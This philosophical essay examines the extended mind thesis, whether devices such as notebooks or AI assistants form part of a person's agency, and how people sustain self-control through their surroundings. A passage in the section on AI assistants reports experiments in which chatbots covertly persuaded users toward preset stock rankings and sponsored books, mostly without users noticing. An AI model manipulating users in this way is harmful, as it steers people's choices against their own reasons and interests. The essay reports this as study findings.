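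Clark replies that the argument required only that the stored information be ready to guide reasoning and behaviour as beliefs do, not that notebook and brain work alike in detail. This seems fair, because if Inga had an unusual brain in which old names never interfered with new ones, we would still say she believed the museum was on 53rd Street. Rupert's findings are more damaging to the stronger claim that psychologists should study notebooks and brains as examples of one kind of memory.

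Some later defenders, including John Sutton and Menary, no longer rely on the resemblance. In their view, an outside object can be part of a person's thinking because it complements the brain, doing something the brain does badly. Written lists, for example, are useful because they stay the same while human memories fade and change. The differences Rupert points out then become an advantage, but this view gives up premise 2, and with it the original argument. Also, one thing can complement another without being part of the result, as an oven helps turn flour into bread without being part of the loaf. Sutton and Menary therefore need to show that the brain and the object work so closely together that nobody could explain separately what each contributes.

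Rupert proposes instead that the mind uses tools without including them. This embedded view of cognition gives a straightforward account of the museum visit. Otto wants to see the exhibition and believes that his notebook contains the address. He comes to believe that the museum is on 53rd Street only when he looks it up. Clark and Chalmers object that this explanation takes "one step too many". They argue that it would require mentioning the notebook to explain nearly everything Otto does, although nobody explains Inga's behaviour by mentioning her beliefs about her own memory.

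But the additional step sometimes explains what Otto does. If he leaves his notebook on a bus, he will phone the bus company because he has beliefs about the notebook. Rupert also argues that when both theories account for the same facts, researchers should prefer the one that departs less from what they already accept. This favors the embedded view, but only among people who don't already find it arbitrary to say that the mind ends at the skin.

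### How far the mind would spread

Rupert's other main objection involves telephone directory assistance. Otto can ring the operator at any time, easily gets the number he wants, and believes whatever the operator tells him. He therefore seems to meet the first three conditions, which leads to the absurd conclusion that he already has a belief about what every listed person's number is, including people he has never heard of.

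The requirement of past acceptance avoids this result, since Otto has never accepted any of those numbers. But Rupert thinks the requirement creates a new problem, because conscious acceptance happens inside the body. If nothing outside can count as a belief until the inner mind has approved it, the inner mind has a special authority, and it becomes natural to describe the notebook as its tool.

As Rupert grants, the extended mind thesis can allow for such an authority, because it requires only that some parts of the mind be outside. The same reasoning would also wrongly exclude the memories stored in Inga's brain from her mind, since her conscious thought has authority over them too. She can recall a memory and decide that it must be wrong. Sterelny's condition avoids the problem differently, because Otto has not tailored the directory to himself.

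A related worry is that people would know far too much if their knowledge included everything on their devices. Carter and Kallestrup respond by setting conditions on how well an outside process must fit into the rest of a person's thinking. Clark and Chalmers accept that some cases will be unclear. They expect the internet to fail several of their criteria for most people, while a waiter at a favourite restaurant might hold some of a regular customer's beliefs about meals. Such cases aren't a serious objection, since it can also be unclear whether someone who struggles to recall an address still believes it.

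### Whose belief it is

If the argument about Otto, the man with a notebook in his pocket, succeeds, it could still be understood in two ways. Otto may have a belief that is partly ink on paper, or the believer may be something larger, made up of the man and the notebook together. If Otto leaves his notebook in a drawer overnight, the first reading implies that part of one of his beliefs is in the drawer, and the second implies that part of the believer is.

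The three premises support only the claim that Otto has a belief with an outside part. A person's state or relationship can have parts that are not parts of that person. If Ruth is married, her marriage includes her husband, but he isn't part of her. In the same way, the page can be part of Otto's belief without being part of Otto.

Clark and Chalmers also say that Otto himself is best seen as a combination of a living body and outside resources. They reach this conclusion by adding the premise that the beliefs a person holds without thinking about them are part of who that person is. They believe that anyone who rejects the conclusion must shrink the self to what is conscious at the moment, which would destroy its continuity over time. But Otto may instead be the human being who has those beliefs, and he can have them for years without their being parts of him.

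Clark's reply to Adams and Aizawa makes the two readings easy to confuse, because he describes the notebook as becoming part of a thinking system "such as a human agent". That phrase suggests a larger thinker that includes the notebook, but he can answer the joke about the pencil with only the claim that the notebook can be part of a belief.

The reverse inference also fails. Rupert observes that an animal might extend into its surroundings while all its beliefs remain inside its body. For example, we could count a snail's shell as part of the snail without saying that the snail thinks with its shell.

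The claim that a person and an outside object form a larger thinker faces an objection that applies less directly to the claim that the object is part of a belief. Rupert (2019), in *What Is a Cognitive System?*, notes that psychologists find stable patterns in how individual people perform, even when the materials around them change. The best explanation is that there is at least one thinking system inside the skin. That system and the ways it uses notebooks and other objects already account for what people do, so adding a second system, made up of the first plus the notebook, explains nothing more.

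Rupert does not rule out larger thinkers in principle. He proposes a test for which mechanisms belong to a single thinking system, and it ignores where they are. For each kind of intelligent behaviour, and each group of mechanisms that has contributed to it, the test asks how likely some members of the group are to contribute, given that the rest do. Take avoiding obstacles. One visual mechanism detects edges and another works out shape from shading, and the probability

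P(edge detection | shape from shading)

is close to 1, because whenever shading helps someone to avoid a chair, edge detection almost certainly helps too. The probability of shape from shading given a mechanism that controls movement may be lower, since people can also cross a familiar room in the dark. The thinking system consists of the mechanisms that turn up most often in the groups with high probabilities, across many kinds of behaviour.

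Most people's notebooks would probably fail this test. A notebook may nearly always contribute when its owner looks up an address, but it does nothing when the owner catches a ball or recognises a face. Otto's notebook is more likely to pass because he uses it in so many situations. But meeting the four conditions would not be enough, because they concern how he uses stored information, not how widely the notebook works together with the mechanisms in his brain.

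The two readings give different answers about who chose to visit the museum. If Otto's belief is partly on paper, then Otto chose, and the notebook influenced his route as part of what he believed. The choice would belong to Otto and the notebook together only if the pair were also an agent with its own goals, and Otto alone wanted to see the exhibition.

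## Who acts when the mind includes a device

Someone who accepts that Otto's belief about the address is partly on paper could still argue that the notebook is part of the agent who chose to visit the museum:

1. Some of the states that produce Otto's walk to the museum are partly in his notebook.
2. An agent consists of whatever produces its actions.
3. Therefore the notebook is part of the agent who walks to the museum.

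Suppose the extended mind thesis is true of Otto's belief. Premise 1 then follows, but the argument still needs premise 2, because a belief can have parts that aren't parts of the believer. Rowlands (2009) and Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues (2025), in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?*, both treat what makes up a person's thinking and what makes up the thinker or agent as separate questions.

Premise 2 has an odd consequence in the case of the waiter who remembers what a regular customer likes. When the customer orders "the usual", something in the waiter's head helps to produce the order, so by premise 2 a piece of the waiter's brain would be part of the customer. It is more natural to say that the customer relies on the waiter's memory.

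The best case for premise 2 comes from people who depend on a device so heavily that losing it changes what they can do. One is Neil Harbisson, whom Barbara Tomczyk discusses in *The Locus of Agency in Extended Cognitive Systems* (2023). He sees only in monochrome, and a device in the bone at the back of his skull turns colours into sounds. He regards it as part of his body. Mirko Farina and Andrea Lavazza argue that someone who suddenly loses such a device is no longer the same moral agent. They think it would be unjust to hold someone fully responsible for failing, without the device, at something they had always done with it, and that the law should protect the device as it protects the body.

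These are good reasons to take the loss seriously, but they don't settle what the agent consists of. A blind man whose guide dog dies also loses abilities, and it would be unfair to blame him for getting lost, but the dog was never part of him.

### Tomczyk's case for keeping agency in the human being

Tomczyk accepts that thinking can extend into a device. She also accepts that a device can help make up the mental states behind an autonomous action, meaning one over which the agent has authority. She denies that the agent extends. Her main argument is about systems that combine one human being with one device:

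1. An autonomous agent must experience itself as the cause of its actions, and must understand what its own beliefs and intentions are about.
2. In such a system, only the human being has this experience and understanding.
3. Therefore only the human being is an autonomous agent.

She concludes that credit and blame belong to the human being. In her view, Otto is the one who remembers and decides, even if the notebook's contents make up his memory.

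To support the claim about experience, Tomczyk draws on Tim Bayne, who suggests that agents may need the feeling of agency to form and keep track of plans, and that this feeling may be how they know they are acting at all. People who never felt in control would not believe that they were, and it would be hard to hold them responsible.

Both suggestions concern what the feeling does for people. A navigation device tracks whether a car is following its route and presumably feels nothing, so tracking doesn't always require a feeling. Experience is also not among List's three conditions for free will. Tomczyk's premise is more plausible as a claim about blame, because there seems little point in blaming something that can't be aware of what it did.

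Her reason for thinking that only the human being has the experience comes from Chalmers, who argues that consciousness requires information to be directly available for controlling a person's behaviour as a whole. The address in the notebook must travel from the page to Otto's eye, then to his visual cortex, and then to the parts of the brain that exercise this control. Whatever underlies consciousness in the brain needs to include only part of that last stage. This excludes the notebook, because Otto has to read it, but it might not exclude an implant that delivered information straight to the last stage. The argument therefore places the limit at perception and action rather than at the skin.

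The step to the conclusion is weaker. Otto's feet presumably have no experience of acting, but they are parts of the agent who walks to 53rd Street. A whole can get an ability from one of its parts, so even if only the human part of a system is conscious, the agent could still be the whole system. Tomczyk needs a reason to count Otto's feet as part of the agent but not his notebook. She mentions one when she lists autopoiesis, a living body's continual production of its own parts, among the essential features of agency. Otto's body made his feet and repairs them, but it didn't make his notebook. In a later paper, *I Act Therefore I Live?* (2025), Tomczyk argues that only an enactive notion of agency could show that a larger system containing people is an autonomous agent.

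Tomczyk also argues that a self is a higher-level property of a physical system and so has no location, which would mean it can't extend into a notebook. But if a self has no location, it isn't inside the body either, so the argument gives no reason to draw the agent's boundary at the skin.

Tomczyk adds a practical worry about punishment. Suppose Otto commits a crime and remembers it only because he wrote it down. If Otto and his notebook committed the crime together, a court would have to punish them both, which seems absurd because only Otto could understand the punishment. She grants that such consequences can motivate her view but can't prove it. A defender of extended agents could also reply that a prison would be holding the pair if it let Otto keep his notebook.

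She limits this argument to devices without intentions, such as notebooks. If a device came to have consciousness and intentions of its own, it and the person working with it would form a system with more than one subject. She thinks questions about that system's agency would then resemble questions about groups, but her argument leaves them open.

### Control, teams and shared responsibility

Gentry (2020), in *Extended Control Systems*, argues that control can extend beyond the body and that extended control may be a more useful idea than extended thinking. He adapts Josh Shepherd's account, on which people have more control the more closely a result matches their goal and the more reliably they would get such a result in different conditions. The result must also come about in the normal way. A basketball player whose wild shot goes in because of a gust of wind has little control over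 it.

Gentry's main example is a camera with autofocus. When the picture is out of focus, the light inside the camera forms two images that don't line up. The camera measures the mismatch, calculates how far to move the lens, moves it and measures again. This loop may keep a sprinter in focus better than a photographer could by hand, so by Shepherd's standards the camera controls the lens. Gentry thinks the photographer and the camera form one control system if the camera processes information about what it controls, and the photographer has reasonable expectations of the camera and delegates the focusing to it.

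Otto's notebook would do badly on these criteria because it stores an address without responding to anything, while a GPS device does well. Gentry thinks the device can even change the route without taking control from a driver who expects it to. The driver loses control if she doesn't expect the change, or if it takes her far from where she wanted to go.

Tomczyk describes a related failure in a wheelchair whose user steers it through a device that reads brain activity. Suppose the user intends to move forward, but the device takes over because of an error and happens to move the chair forward. The chair moves as the user intended, but the user didn't move it.

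Gentry needs to show that the photographer and the camera are one system rather than two that interact. He borrows the idea that individuals make up a group agent when they and the group perform the same action. The photographer and the camera take a focused picture, and so does the system. But someone who doubts that they form a further system will also doubt that it takes pictures. Gentry also counts anything with goal-directed behaviour as an agent, including the camera, and he takes no position on whether control brings responsibility. His view is therefore compatible with Tomczyk's. A photographer can control a picture through his camera and still be the only one to blame for photographing someone who asked him not to.

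A team might have a better claim to be an agent in its own right than a camera and its owner. Blomberg's *Do socio-technical systems cognise?* examines Edwin Hutchins's study of a team that navigated a large navy ship near land. Every few minutes, two sailors sighted landmarks and telephoned the directions to a colleague, who wrote them in a log. Another sailor drew the directions as lines on a chart, and the point where the lines crossed was the ship's position. Hutchins described the sailors and their instruments as a single system that perceives, remembers and detects errors.

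Blomberg points out that this claim is independent of the extended mind thesis. A sailor's thinking could include his instruments without the team being an agent, and the team could be an agent even if each sailor's thinking stayed in his head. Critics reply that the sailors and what they tell one another already explain everything the team does. Blomberg tentatively suggests that it might still be useful to treat a system as an agent when it contains representations that guide what it does but aren't representations for any of its members. He doesn't say whether anyone should accept that such systems are agents.

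Otto and his notebook fail this test because Otto understands everything in the notebook. Ruth and a pocket calculator would pass it, since the calculator uses binary digits that mean nothing to her, but nobody would conclude that they form another agent. Hidden representations are therefore not enough to make a pair an agent, and the pair would at least need a goal of its own.

Cash (2010), in *Extended Cognition, Personal Responsibility, And Relational Autonomy*, disagrees with Tomczyk more directly. He argues that if thinking extends, the reasons for an action might best belong to a wider entity that the person is only part of. He draws on feminist criticism of individualist accounts of autonomy to treat individual responsibility as a special case of something communal, and individuals as "merely one of many possible loci of cognition, action, and responsibility". Hanson (2008), in *The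 anachronism of moral individualism and the responsibility of extended agency*, also wants to hold combinations of people and things responsible, and treats moral responsibility as a kind of causal responsibility.

This is plausible for a company, which can respond to criticism by changing its rules. It is less plausible for Otto and his notebook. If an error in the notebook leads Otto to the wrong street, only Otto can accept the criticism and correct the page. The notebook could share the responsibility if being responsible meant only being among the causes, but then a patch of ice could also share the responsibility when Otto slips on it.

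### The disappearing agent

Tomczyk and her opponents disagree about how large the agent is, but they all assume that there is one. An ordinary explanation of Otto's walk makes even that assumption puzzling. His wish to see the exhibition and his belief about the address cause an intention, which causes his legs to move. Earlier events caused the wish and the belief. Otto himself is not among these causes. He seems to be only the place where they occur, with nothing left for him to do. Philosophers call this the problem of the disappearing agent.

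The problem arises even if every cause is inside Otto's skull. The extended mind thesis makes it harder to ignore because it rules out the tempting answer that Otto is whatever happens inside his head.

Some philosophers, including Roderick Chisholm, answer that the agent is a cause in its own right. On this view Otto himself, as a lasting thing, causes his decision, and no event inside him determines it. This fits the experience of many people, who feel that they, rather than their desires, are the source of what they do. But it is hard to see how a person could cause something except through events in that person. The view also leaves open whether Otto, as a lasting thing, includes his notebook.

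The alternative is that Otto's choosing consists in the parts working together in the right way. When footballers pass the ball and one of them scores, the team has scored, though no extra player called "the team" touched the ball. Similarly, Otto can choose without being an additional cause alongside the parts.

This answer works only if some processes amount to choosing and others don't. Dust causes a sneeze through a series of events in the body, but nobody chooses to sneeze. Choosing seems to involve comparing options and settling on one based on what one cares about, while remaining able to change one's mind for a good reason. Premise 2 of the argument for extended agents makes no distinction between choosing and the other processes that produce an action. A more useful test of who chose is whether a device only supplies information or also does some of the comparing and settling.

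### Three versions of Otto's visit

Suppose first that everything in Otto's notebook is accurate. He reads the museum's address and goes there. He chose to go, whether his belief about the address was in the notebook all along or he acquired it when he read the page. Either way, he wanted to go, could have stayed at home, and would have changed his plans if he had read that the museum was shut.

Otto would be in trouble without his notebook, as other people are when they lose something they rely on. *Let it go* reports that people who trust their reminders do worse when the reminders unexpectedly stop. They may have made less effort to remember, though the surprise could also play a part. If Otto lost his notebook and missed the exhibition, his dependence on it would be a reason not to blame him, but it wouldn't show that the notebook had ever chosen anything.

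Suppose someone secretly changes "53rd Street" to "51st Street". Otto still chose to visit the museum, and he walks to 51st Street only because he thinks the museum is there. The forger could interfere more seriously by adding that the exhibition has closed and that Otto has decided to visit the aquarium instead. When Otto then goes to the aquarium, he still makes the choice, but it originates partly in the forger's wish, as Ruth's purchase of gin originated partly in her brother's.

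If the notebook is part of Otto's mind, the forger has tampered with his mind, and if it isn't, the forger has lied to him. Tampering with a mind sounds worse, and perhaps the law should punish it more severely, but whether the notebook is part of his mind makes no difference to who chose. The case also counts against the suggestion, which Tomczyk finds in Farina and Lavazza, that a device is no longer an outside threat to people's autonomy once it is part of them, because the forged line threatens Otto's autonomy whether or not the notebook is part of him.

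Telakivi and colleagues imagine a more extreme case. Jari buys a device to improve his memory, and it begins to show him vivid images of events that never took place. Eventually he bases his moral thinking on a false picture of his past, and Telakivi and colleagues conclude that he can no longer deliberate adequately about moral questions. One forged line doesn't do this to Otto, who can still reason well from what he has read, but a notebook full of forgeries might. A forger who could change what Otto values would raise a further question about his freedom.

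In the last version, Otto has replaced the notebook with an AI assistant. When he tells it he has a free afternoon, it proposes the museum, the aquarium and a concert, ranks them in that order, and explains why the museum would suit him. Otto goes to the museum. Unlike a notebook, the assistant has done some of the comparing.

Two experiments from 2026 measured how far an AI system can shift people's choices. In *Annie, Are You Okay?*, Rahman, Cowan and Desai (2026) asked 240 people to rank three pharmaceutical stocks, discuss them with an AI and rank them again. The information supported several different rankings, and the researchers decided in advance which one the AI would argue for, whatever the participant thought. For half of the participants, the AI personalized its arguments to their values and personal details, while its recommendation and evidence stayed the same. In this personalized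 group, 59.2% changed their ranking, compared with 35.0% of the others. The personalized group also felt more influenced, but didn't rate the AI as more correct or trustworthy. Everyone talked to an AI, so the experiment doesn't show how many of the 35.0% would have changed their ranking anyway.

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, let 2,012 people who regularly read e-books pick one to receive. They had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. Among people using an ordinary search page with sponsored books near the top, 22.4% picked one, which is close to chance. When a chatbot showed the sponsored books first but described them neutrally, 26.8% did. When the researchers also told the chatbot to persuade people to take sponsored books, 61.2% did, and only 22.3% of that group noticed any bias. Warning people beforehand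 and labelling the sponsored books made little difference, since 55.5% still picked one.

The instruction to persuade seems to have changed the choice of about 34 people in every 100, the gap between 26.8% and 61.2%. These people had alternatives and acted on their own intentions, so they may well have met List's conditions for free will, but an instruction they knew nothing about changed what they intended.

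The researchers also offered everyone a dollar in place of the book. Only about a third kept the book, and persuasion made no significant difference. When people then learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. Most of those who had kept their book still did, perhaps because the chatbot had interested them in books they really wanted, or because people tend to stand by their choices.

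Who chose the museum therefore depends on how Otto uses the ranking. If he reads the assistant's reasons and would have picked the aquarium had he remembered that the museum is crowded on Fridays, he made the choice himself, using the assistant's advice as he might use a friend's.

But Otto may be more like Reko, another character Telakivi and colleagues imagine. Reko's assistant plans his day, suggests replies to his messages and sometimes advises him to drop tasks, until he feels that he is no longer in charge of his decisions. Telakivi and colleagues conclude that his choices now come from the device and that it has undermined his status as a moral agent. If Otto always takes the top suggestion, where he goes depends on the assistant's ranking and not on his own reasons. He chose to follow the assistant and is responsible for that, but he didn't choose the museum over the aquarium. He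 is like someone who lets a coin decide, or a friend if the assistant is an agent.

Telakivi and colleagues suggest counting a device as part of the agent when it supplies an ability that moral agency requires, such as impulse control, and as outside the agent when it suppresses one, as Reko's device does. Their proposal fits many people's intuitions, but it can't explain why Reko is less responsible, because they have to decide that he has lost control before they can place the device outside him.

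AI assistants also pose a problem for the extended mind thesis, since one of its conditions was that Otto automatically accepts what he reads. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) describes automatic acceptance as the main way that teams of people and AI fail, and concludes that people who use a language model well are consulting it rather than extending their minds. The case for counting the assistant as part of Otto's mind weakens as he checks it more carefully, but he becomes easier to steer the less he checks it.

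Clark thinks that generative AI can in principle be a working part of a person's thinking. *Doom Researching* (Jose et al., 2026) reports that he recommends "extended cognitive hygiene", critical habits meant to ensure that handing over thinking to a machine improves people's own thinking and doesn't degrade it. Such habits would help Otto if he knew when to be suspicious, but most of the people whom the chatbot steered towards sponsored books noticed nothing suspicious.

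Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024), in *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, propose "midtended" cognition as a category between what a person creates under their own direction and what an extended process produces. It seems to fit a case in which Otto types "This afternoon I'd like to" and the assistant finishes the sentence with "see the new exhibition". If Otto thinks this is just what he wants, even he may be unable to tell whether he already had the wish or has just acquired it.

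## Self-control that relies on the surroundings

The chatbot that promoted sponsored books changed what people chose by changing what was in front of them. People also do this to themselves on purpose. Martin has decided to stop drinking whisky on weeknights. He expects to want some on Monday evening, so on Sunday he locks the drinks cabinet and gives a neighbour the key. On Monday he drinks tea. He has kept to his plan, but it is odd to credit this to a strong will, since he needed very little willpower on Monday with the whisky locked away.

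Heath and Anderson, in *Procrastination and the Extended Will*, argue that people usually keep to their plans with help from their surroundings. They think philosophers overrate willpower, the inner strength to resist temptation, and suspect that much of what looks like willpower comes from people arranging their lives so that they seldom need it. They call this the "extended will", by analogy with the extended mind. As evidence, they note that only 15–20% of adults describe themselves as chronic procrastinators, fewer than they would expect from experiments on how people weigh the future. This evidence is weak because people may flatter themselves in surveys, but Heath and Anderson's account of how particular arrangements work doesn't depend on it.

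### Why Sunday's plan fails on Monday

Heath and Anderson describe failures of self-control with a model called hyperbolic discounting. People value a benefit less the longer they must wait for it, and each extra hour of waiting matters most when the benefit is close. A common version of the model is

V = A / (1 + kD),

where A is how good the benefit will be when it arrives, D is the delay, k is the person's impatience, and V is how much the person values the benefit now.

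Suppose Martin's k is 1, with D measured in days. A whisky at nine on Monday evening is worth 5 to him, and a clear head at nine on Tuesday morning is worth 7. At nine on Sunday evening the whisky is a day away and the clear head a day and a half away, so he values them at 5/2 = 2.5 and 7/2.5 = 2.8. He plans to stay sober. By nine on Monday evening the whisky is worth the full 5, while the clear head is worth 7/1.5, or about 4.7. He now prefers the whisky, and on Tuesday he will regret it. If he had discounted by the same percentage for every day of delay, his preference would not have reversed.

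Heath and Anderson stress that people who give in like this are still in control of what they are doing. Unlike someone in a rage, Martin would pour the whisky because he preferred it at the time, and he could well meet List's conditions for free will as he poured it. But he lacks control over whether he acts on Monday as he decided to on Sunday.

A timer that opened the cabinet two hours after Martin pressed a button could give him that control. At nine on Monday, the whisky would then be worth only 5/(1 + 1/12), or about 4.6, which is slightly less than the clear head. He would not press the button, though he would be just as impatient as before. The numbers are invented, but Heath and Anderson observe that a short delay is often enough to keep people from wasting time.

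### Obstacles, contracts and other people

Heath and Anderson call obstacles of this kind "ladders". Someone who reads the news instead of working might delete the bookmark or install software that blocks the web. People can also make the right action easier. The architect Gerrit Rietveld put a fold-down desk with pens and postage beside the front door of a house he designed in 1924, so that its owner could answer letters as soon as she opened them.

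*What's Inside Is All that Counts?*, by Bermúdez, Murray and colleagues, reviews studies in which changing the situation helped students do better and led people to eat less high-calorie food. People with good self-control also seem to avoid temptations more than they resist them. But Bermúdez and colleagues add that purely mental methods sometimes work just as well.

People can also bind themselves in advance. Ulysses ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and ignore whatever he told them later. A commitment contract is a milder version, in which people agree to lose something if they fail. Bermúdez and colleagues imagine a smoker who promises to pay $2,000 if her co-workers catch her smoking. She can still smoke, but she risks losing the money. A contract with oneself is less likely to work, because the person who broke it would also have to enforce it. In *Recomposing the Will*, Hall,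 Johansson and de Léon (2013) include contracts with oneself among the tricks people try, and think that attempts to enforce them fail.

Deadlines often work even when everyone knows they are artificial and nothing bad will happen if they are missed. Heath and Anderson explain this, from common experience rather than an experiment, by saying that a deadline is a commitment to another person. Their best evidence about what happens when people lose such supports is that students procrastinate far more than other people in their first years at college, though this predicts little about how they work elsewhere. Heath and Anderson suggest that these students have left behind their parents' supervision and their home routines. That would explain why the problem is temporary, but so would the unusual nature of college work, with its long assignments and distant exams.

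Other people's expectations can help even when there is no deadline. Some people exercise only if they play a team sport, because they don't want to let their teammates down. Couples divide up self-control as they divide up housework. For example, the one less likely to buy junk food does the shopping. They may also give each other a "license to nag". Heath and Anderson think the subtlest method is to choose one's company, since people who spend time with hard workers tend to imitate them.

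### If-then plans

Psychologists have tested if-then plans, or "implementation intentions", far more than other methods. Such a plan links a situation to an action, as in "If I finish dinner, then I will put the kettle on." Gollwitzer and Oettingen describe these plans as delegating control over the start of an action to a cue. In *The effectiveness of implementation intentions in children*, Breitwieser and Reinelt (2026) summarize laboratory evidence that the plan makes people more likely to notice the cue, and that it ties the cue to the action so closely that they begin at once, without having to decide again.

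The largest review, *The when and how of planning* (Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer, 2025), combined 642 tests. Plans helped more when they had an explicit if-then form, when people rehearsed them, and when people were highly motivated to reach the goal. According to The Behavioral Scientist's *Implementation Intentions*, the average effect was d = 0.36 overall and 0.27 for behaviour alone. Here d is the difference between two groups in standard deviations, a measure of how much individuals vary. If d is 0.27, the average person with a plan does better than about 61% of people without one. Studies that find an effect are more likely to get published, and the strictest correction for this reduced the overall average from 0.36 to 0.15.

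Two smaller reviews also found modest benefits. *A systematic review and meta-analysis on the effectiveness of if-then plans* (Melum and Martiny-Huenger, 2026) included only trials in which the plan named a cue that people could perceive and an action they could take immediately, and in which the control group was also encouraged to eat better. Across 12 comparisons with 2,399 adults, all using self-reported intake, planners averaged 0.29 more portions of fruit and vegetables a day than controls. Breitwieser and Reinelt combined 42 studies of children and found an effect of 0.31, on a scale similar to d. The effect was larger in studies with younger children, which suggests that plans help most when people have less self-control.

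Plans seem most useful for things people need to do only once. In a study of 114 women described in the Behavioral Scientist, 92% of those who planned how they would make an appointment for cervical screening attended, compared with 69% of the others. In a trial of 287,228 people by Nickerson and Rogers, callers asked registered Democrats when they would vote and where they would be coming from. Turnout was 43.8% among people assigned to these calls and 42.9% among those assigned to no call. Many people assigned to the calls never answered the phone, so the effect was probably larger for those who did.

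Repeated actions are harder to bring about by planning. *The Limits of Simple Implementation Intentions* reports a trial with 877 gym members. One group chose the days and times of their visits for the next two weeks, while a control group wrote down when they had exercised in the previous two. Unlike the trials of one-time actions, this one found no benefit from planning.

Starting an action automatically may also have a drawback. *Instant habits versus flexible tenacity* reports experiments in which if-then plans helped people learn which responses to make but lowered their scores on a later test, probably because they had learned less about what each cue signalled. Someone who acts on a cue without understanding the situation could miss a good reason to do something else.

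### Whether supports are part of the will

These findings show that what people do depends on cues and arrangements around them. As with Ruth's shopping list, this dependence doesn't show that the cues are part of anyone's will. An if-then plan is stored in the planner's memory, and only the cue is in the surroundings. Heath and Anderson discuss if-then plans under psychological strategies, so these plans, though the best-tested method, are not a clear example of an extended will.

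Heath and Anderson come closer to a claim about parts when they discuss arithmetic. Most people can't multiply 43 by 87 in their heads because they can't remember four intermediate results long enough to add them. On an abacus, the beads hold the results, and moving the beads carries out steps of the calculation. They conclude that such objects are often a proper part of the thinking. A locked cabinet, by contrast, only keeps the bottle away from Martin. It doesn't store his reasons for staying sober or carry out any part of weighing the whisky against the clear head.

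Yahya (2021), in *Breaking Beyond the Borders of the Brain*, defends a more cautious position. She separates causes of self-control, which produce it directly and consistently, from influences, which only make conditions more favourable. She argues that the brain and some outside factors, such as calming surroundings and trust in other people, are both causes. If she is right, the brain doesn't produce self-control alone, but the surroundings need not be part of the person who exercises it.

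### Not noticing one's own choices

Martin's method requires him to know what he wants and when he will be tempted. Hall and colleagues doubt that people can find this out reliably by looking inward. In their first experiment, they showed people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes they used a card trick to hand people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. People often failed to notice the switch and gave reasons for picking a face they had rejected. Some praised earrings that the woman they had chosen wasn't wearing.

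Hall and colleagues call this "choice blindness". They found it again in a supermarket, where shoppers chose between two jams or two teas. Shoppers detected fewer than half of the swaps, even between flavours as different as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit. In another study, people rated their agreement with moral statements on a form, and the researchers secretly replaced some of the statements with their opposites. When asked to defend their answers, people noticed about half of the reversals on current issues and fewer of those on general principles.

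Hall and colleagues take this to support Daniel Dennett's view that intentions are patterns in what a whole person does over time, and that people learn about their own intentions partly by interpreting their own behaviour. The experiments are consistent with that view but don't establish it. Someone who invents a reason for choosing the wrong photograph had already chosen the other one before the trick, and may have had a real reason for that choice. The results are better evidence that people can be wrong about why they chose something than that they never chose it.

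If people know themselves partly by observation, better observation should help. Hall and colleagues propose "computer-mediated extrospection", which uses sensors and computers to extend the familiar practice of tracking one's own behaviour. Martin's phone might record that he drinks mostly after late meetings, a pattern he had never noticed. Hall and colleagues pair this with "distributed motivation", which extends the practice of binding oneself in advance. Martin could set the phone to remind him of his plan, or to lock the cabinet, whenever a meeting runs late.

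The same findings suggest a danger. If people will defend choices they didn't make, a device that misreported Martin's habits or goals might lead him to mistake its suggestions for his own wishes. He would be safer if he could inspect the records and knew who had written the program.

### What counts as self-control

Philosophers disagree about whether Martin's locked cabinet is an example of self-control. On a results view, self-control is any process that brings people's conduct into line with their commitments. On a process view, the result must come from the right kind of psychological process, such as effortful resistance. Bermúdez and colleagues compare the smoker who made the $2,000 promise with a friend who keeps a pack of cigarettes in her desk and resists by willpower. If both succeed, they deserve equal credit on a results view, but only the friend deserves credit on a strict process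 view.

Bermúdez and colleagues studied what people ordinarily count as self-control. In one study, 147 people read about students who stayed in to work while their friends went to a bar. Some students resisted the temptation or told themselves that the bar was too loud. Others wore headphones or used an app that locked their phones. The participants counted all of these as self-control, but rated the purely mental methods about 14 points higher on a 100-point scale.

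In a second study, 149 people read stories about someone facing fear or nausea and suggested ways for that person to stick to a commitment. They came up with 919 purely mental methods and 344 that used the surroundings. They thought the mental methods took more effort, yet recommended them about twice as often. But the person in each story was already facing the difficulty, when it was too late to plan ahead. The studies suggest that people treat inner resistance as the central case of self-control and outside help as a less typical one. The studies can't show which view is correct, since ordinary opinion could be mistaken.

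Martin's cabinet is a more direct test. In the original story, he locks it himself. A strict process view implies that he shows no self-control on Monday, because he resists nothing. The view could allow for some on Sunday, when he locked the cabinet, but that was easy because he didn't yet want the whisky. This conclusion seems too harsh. Martin foresaw a problem and dealt with it, and we would think he was less in control of himself if he had left the bottle on the table every week and lost the struggle.

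Now suppose Martin asks his wife, Helen, to lock the cabinet and keep the key. A results view treats this like the first case, and that seems right, because Helen turns the key as a result of his decision. If he asks for the key on Monday and she refuses, she is still doing what he asked her to do on Sunday.

Finally, suppose that Helen locks the cabinet without being asked. Helen controlled Martin in this case because he did nothing to bring his conduct into line with his plan, even if he is grateful. The simplest results view wrongly implies that he controlled himself, since he has the same plan and stays just as sober. A process view gets this case right, but if it requires inner resistance, it can't explain why Martin deserves more credit when Helen locks the cabinet at his request.

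The three cases fit a view between the two. On this view, Martin exercises self-control if he acts as he planned because of his own commitment, whether that commitment works through effort, a lock or another person. The third case can therefore change. If Martin discovers what Helen did and asks her to keep the cabinet locked, the lock becomes a means of carrying out his decision. Many philosophers already hold some intermediate view. Alfred Mele, for example, accepts a results view but limits how the result may come about.

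### Who sets the supports and who can change them

A locked cabinet helps Martin do on Monday what he chose on Sunday, when he had both alternatives. This is a reason to doubt that the lock makes him less free, even though it leaves him with fewer alternatives on Monday. The choice is still his if he needs the lock to carry it out, just as the answer to a long multiplication is still his if he needs paper to work it out.

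Plato raised a more serious worry about such supports. In the *Laws*, a visitor from Athens criticizes Crete for keeping its citizens away from great pleasures. He argues that people who never encounter such pleasures never learn to resist them, and end up as slaves to those who have learned. Martin might likewise be helpless at a party with an open bar. But outside supports can also build an ability. Heath and Anderson describe older Chinese merchants who have used an abacus for so long that they can calculate without one, though their fingers still move slightly. Experiments would be needed to find out whether months of locked cabinets would make Martin better or worse at resisting alcohol at parties.

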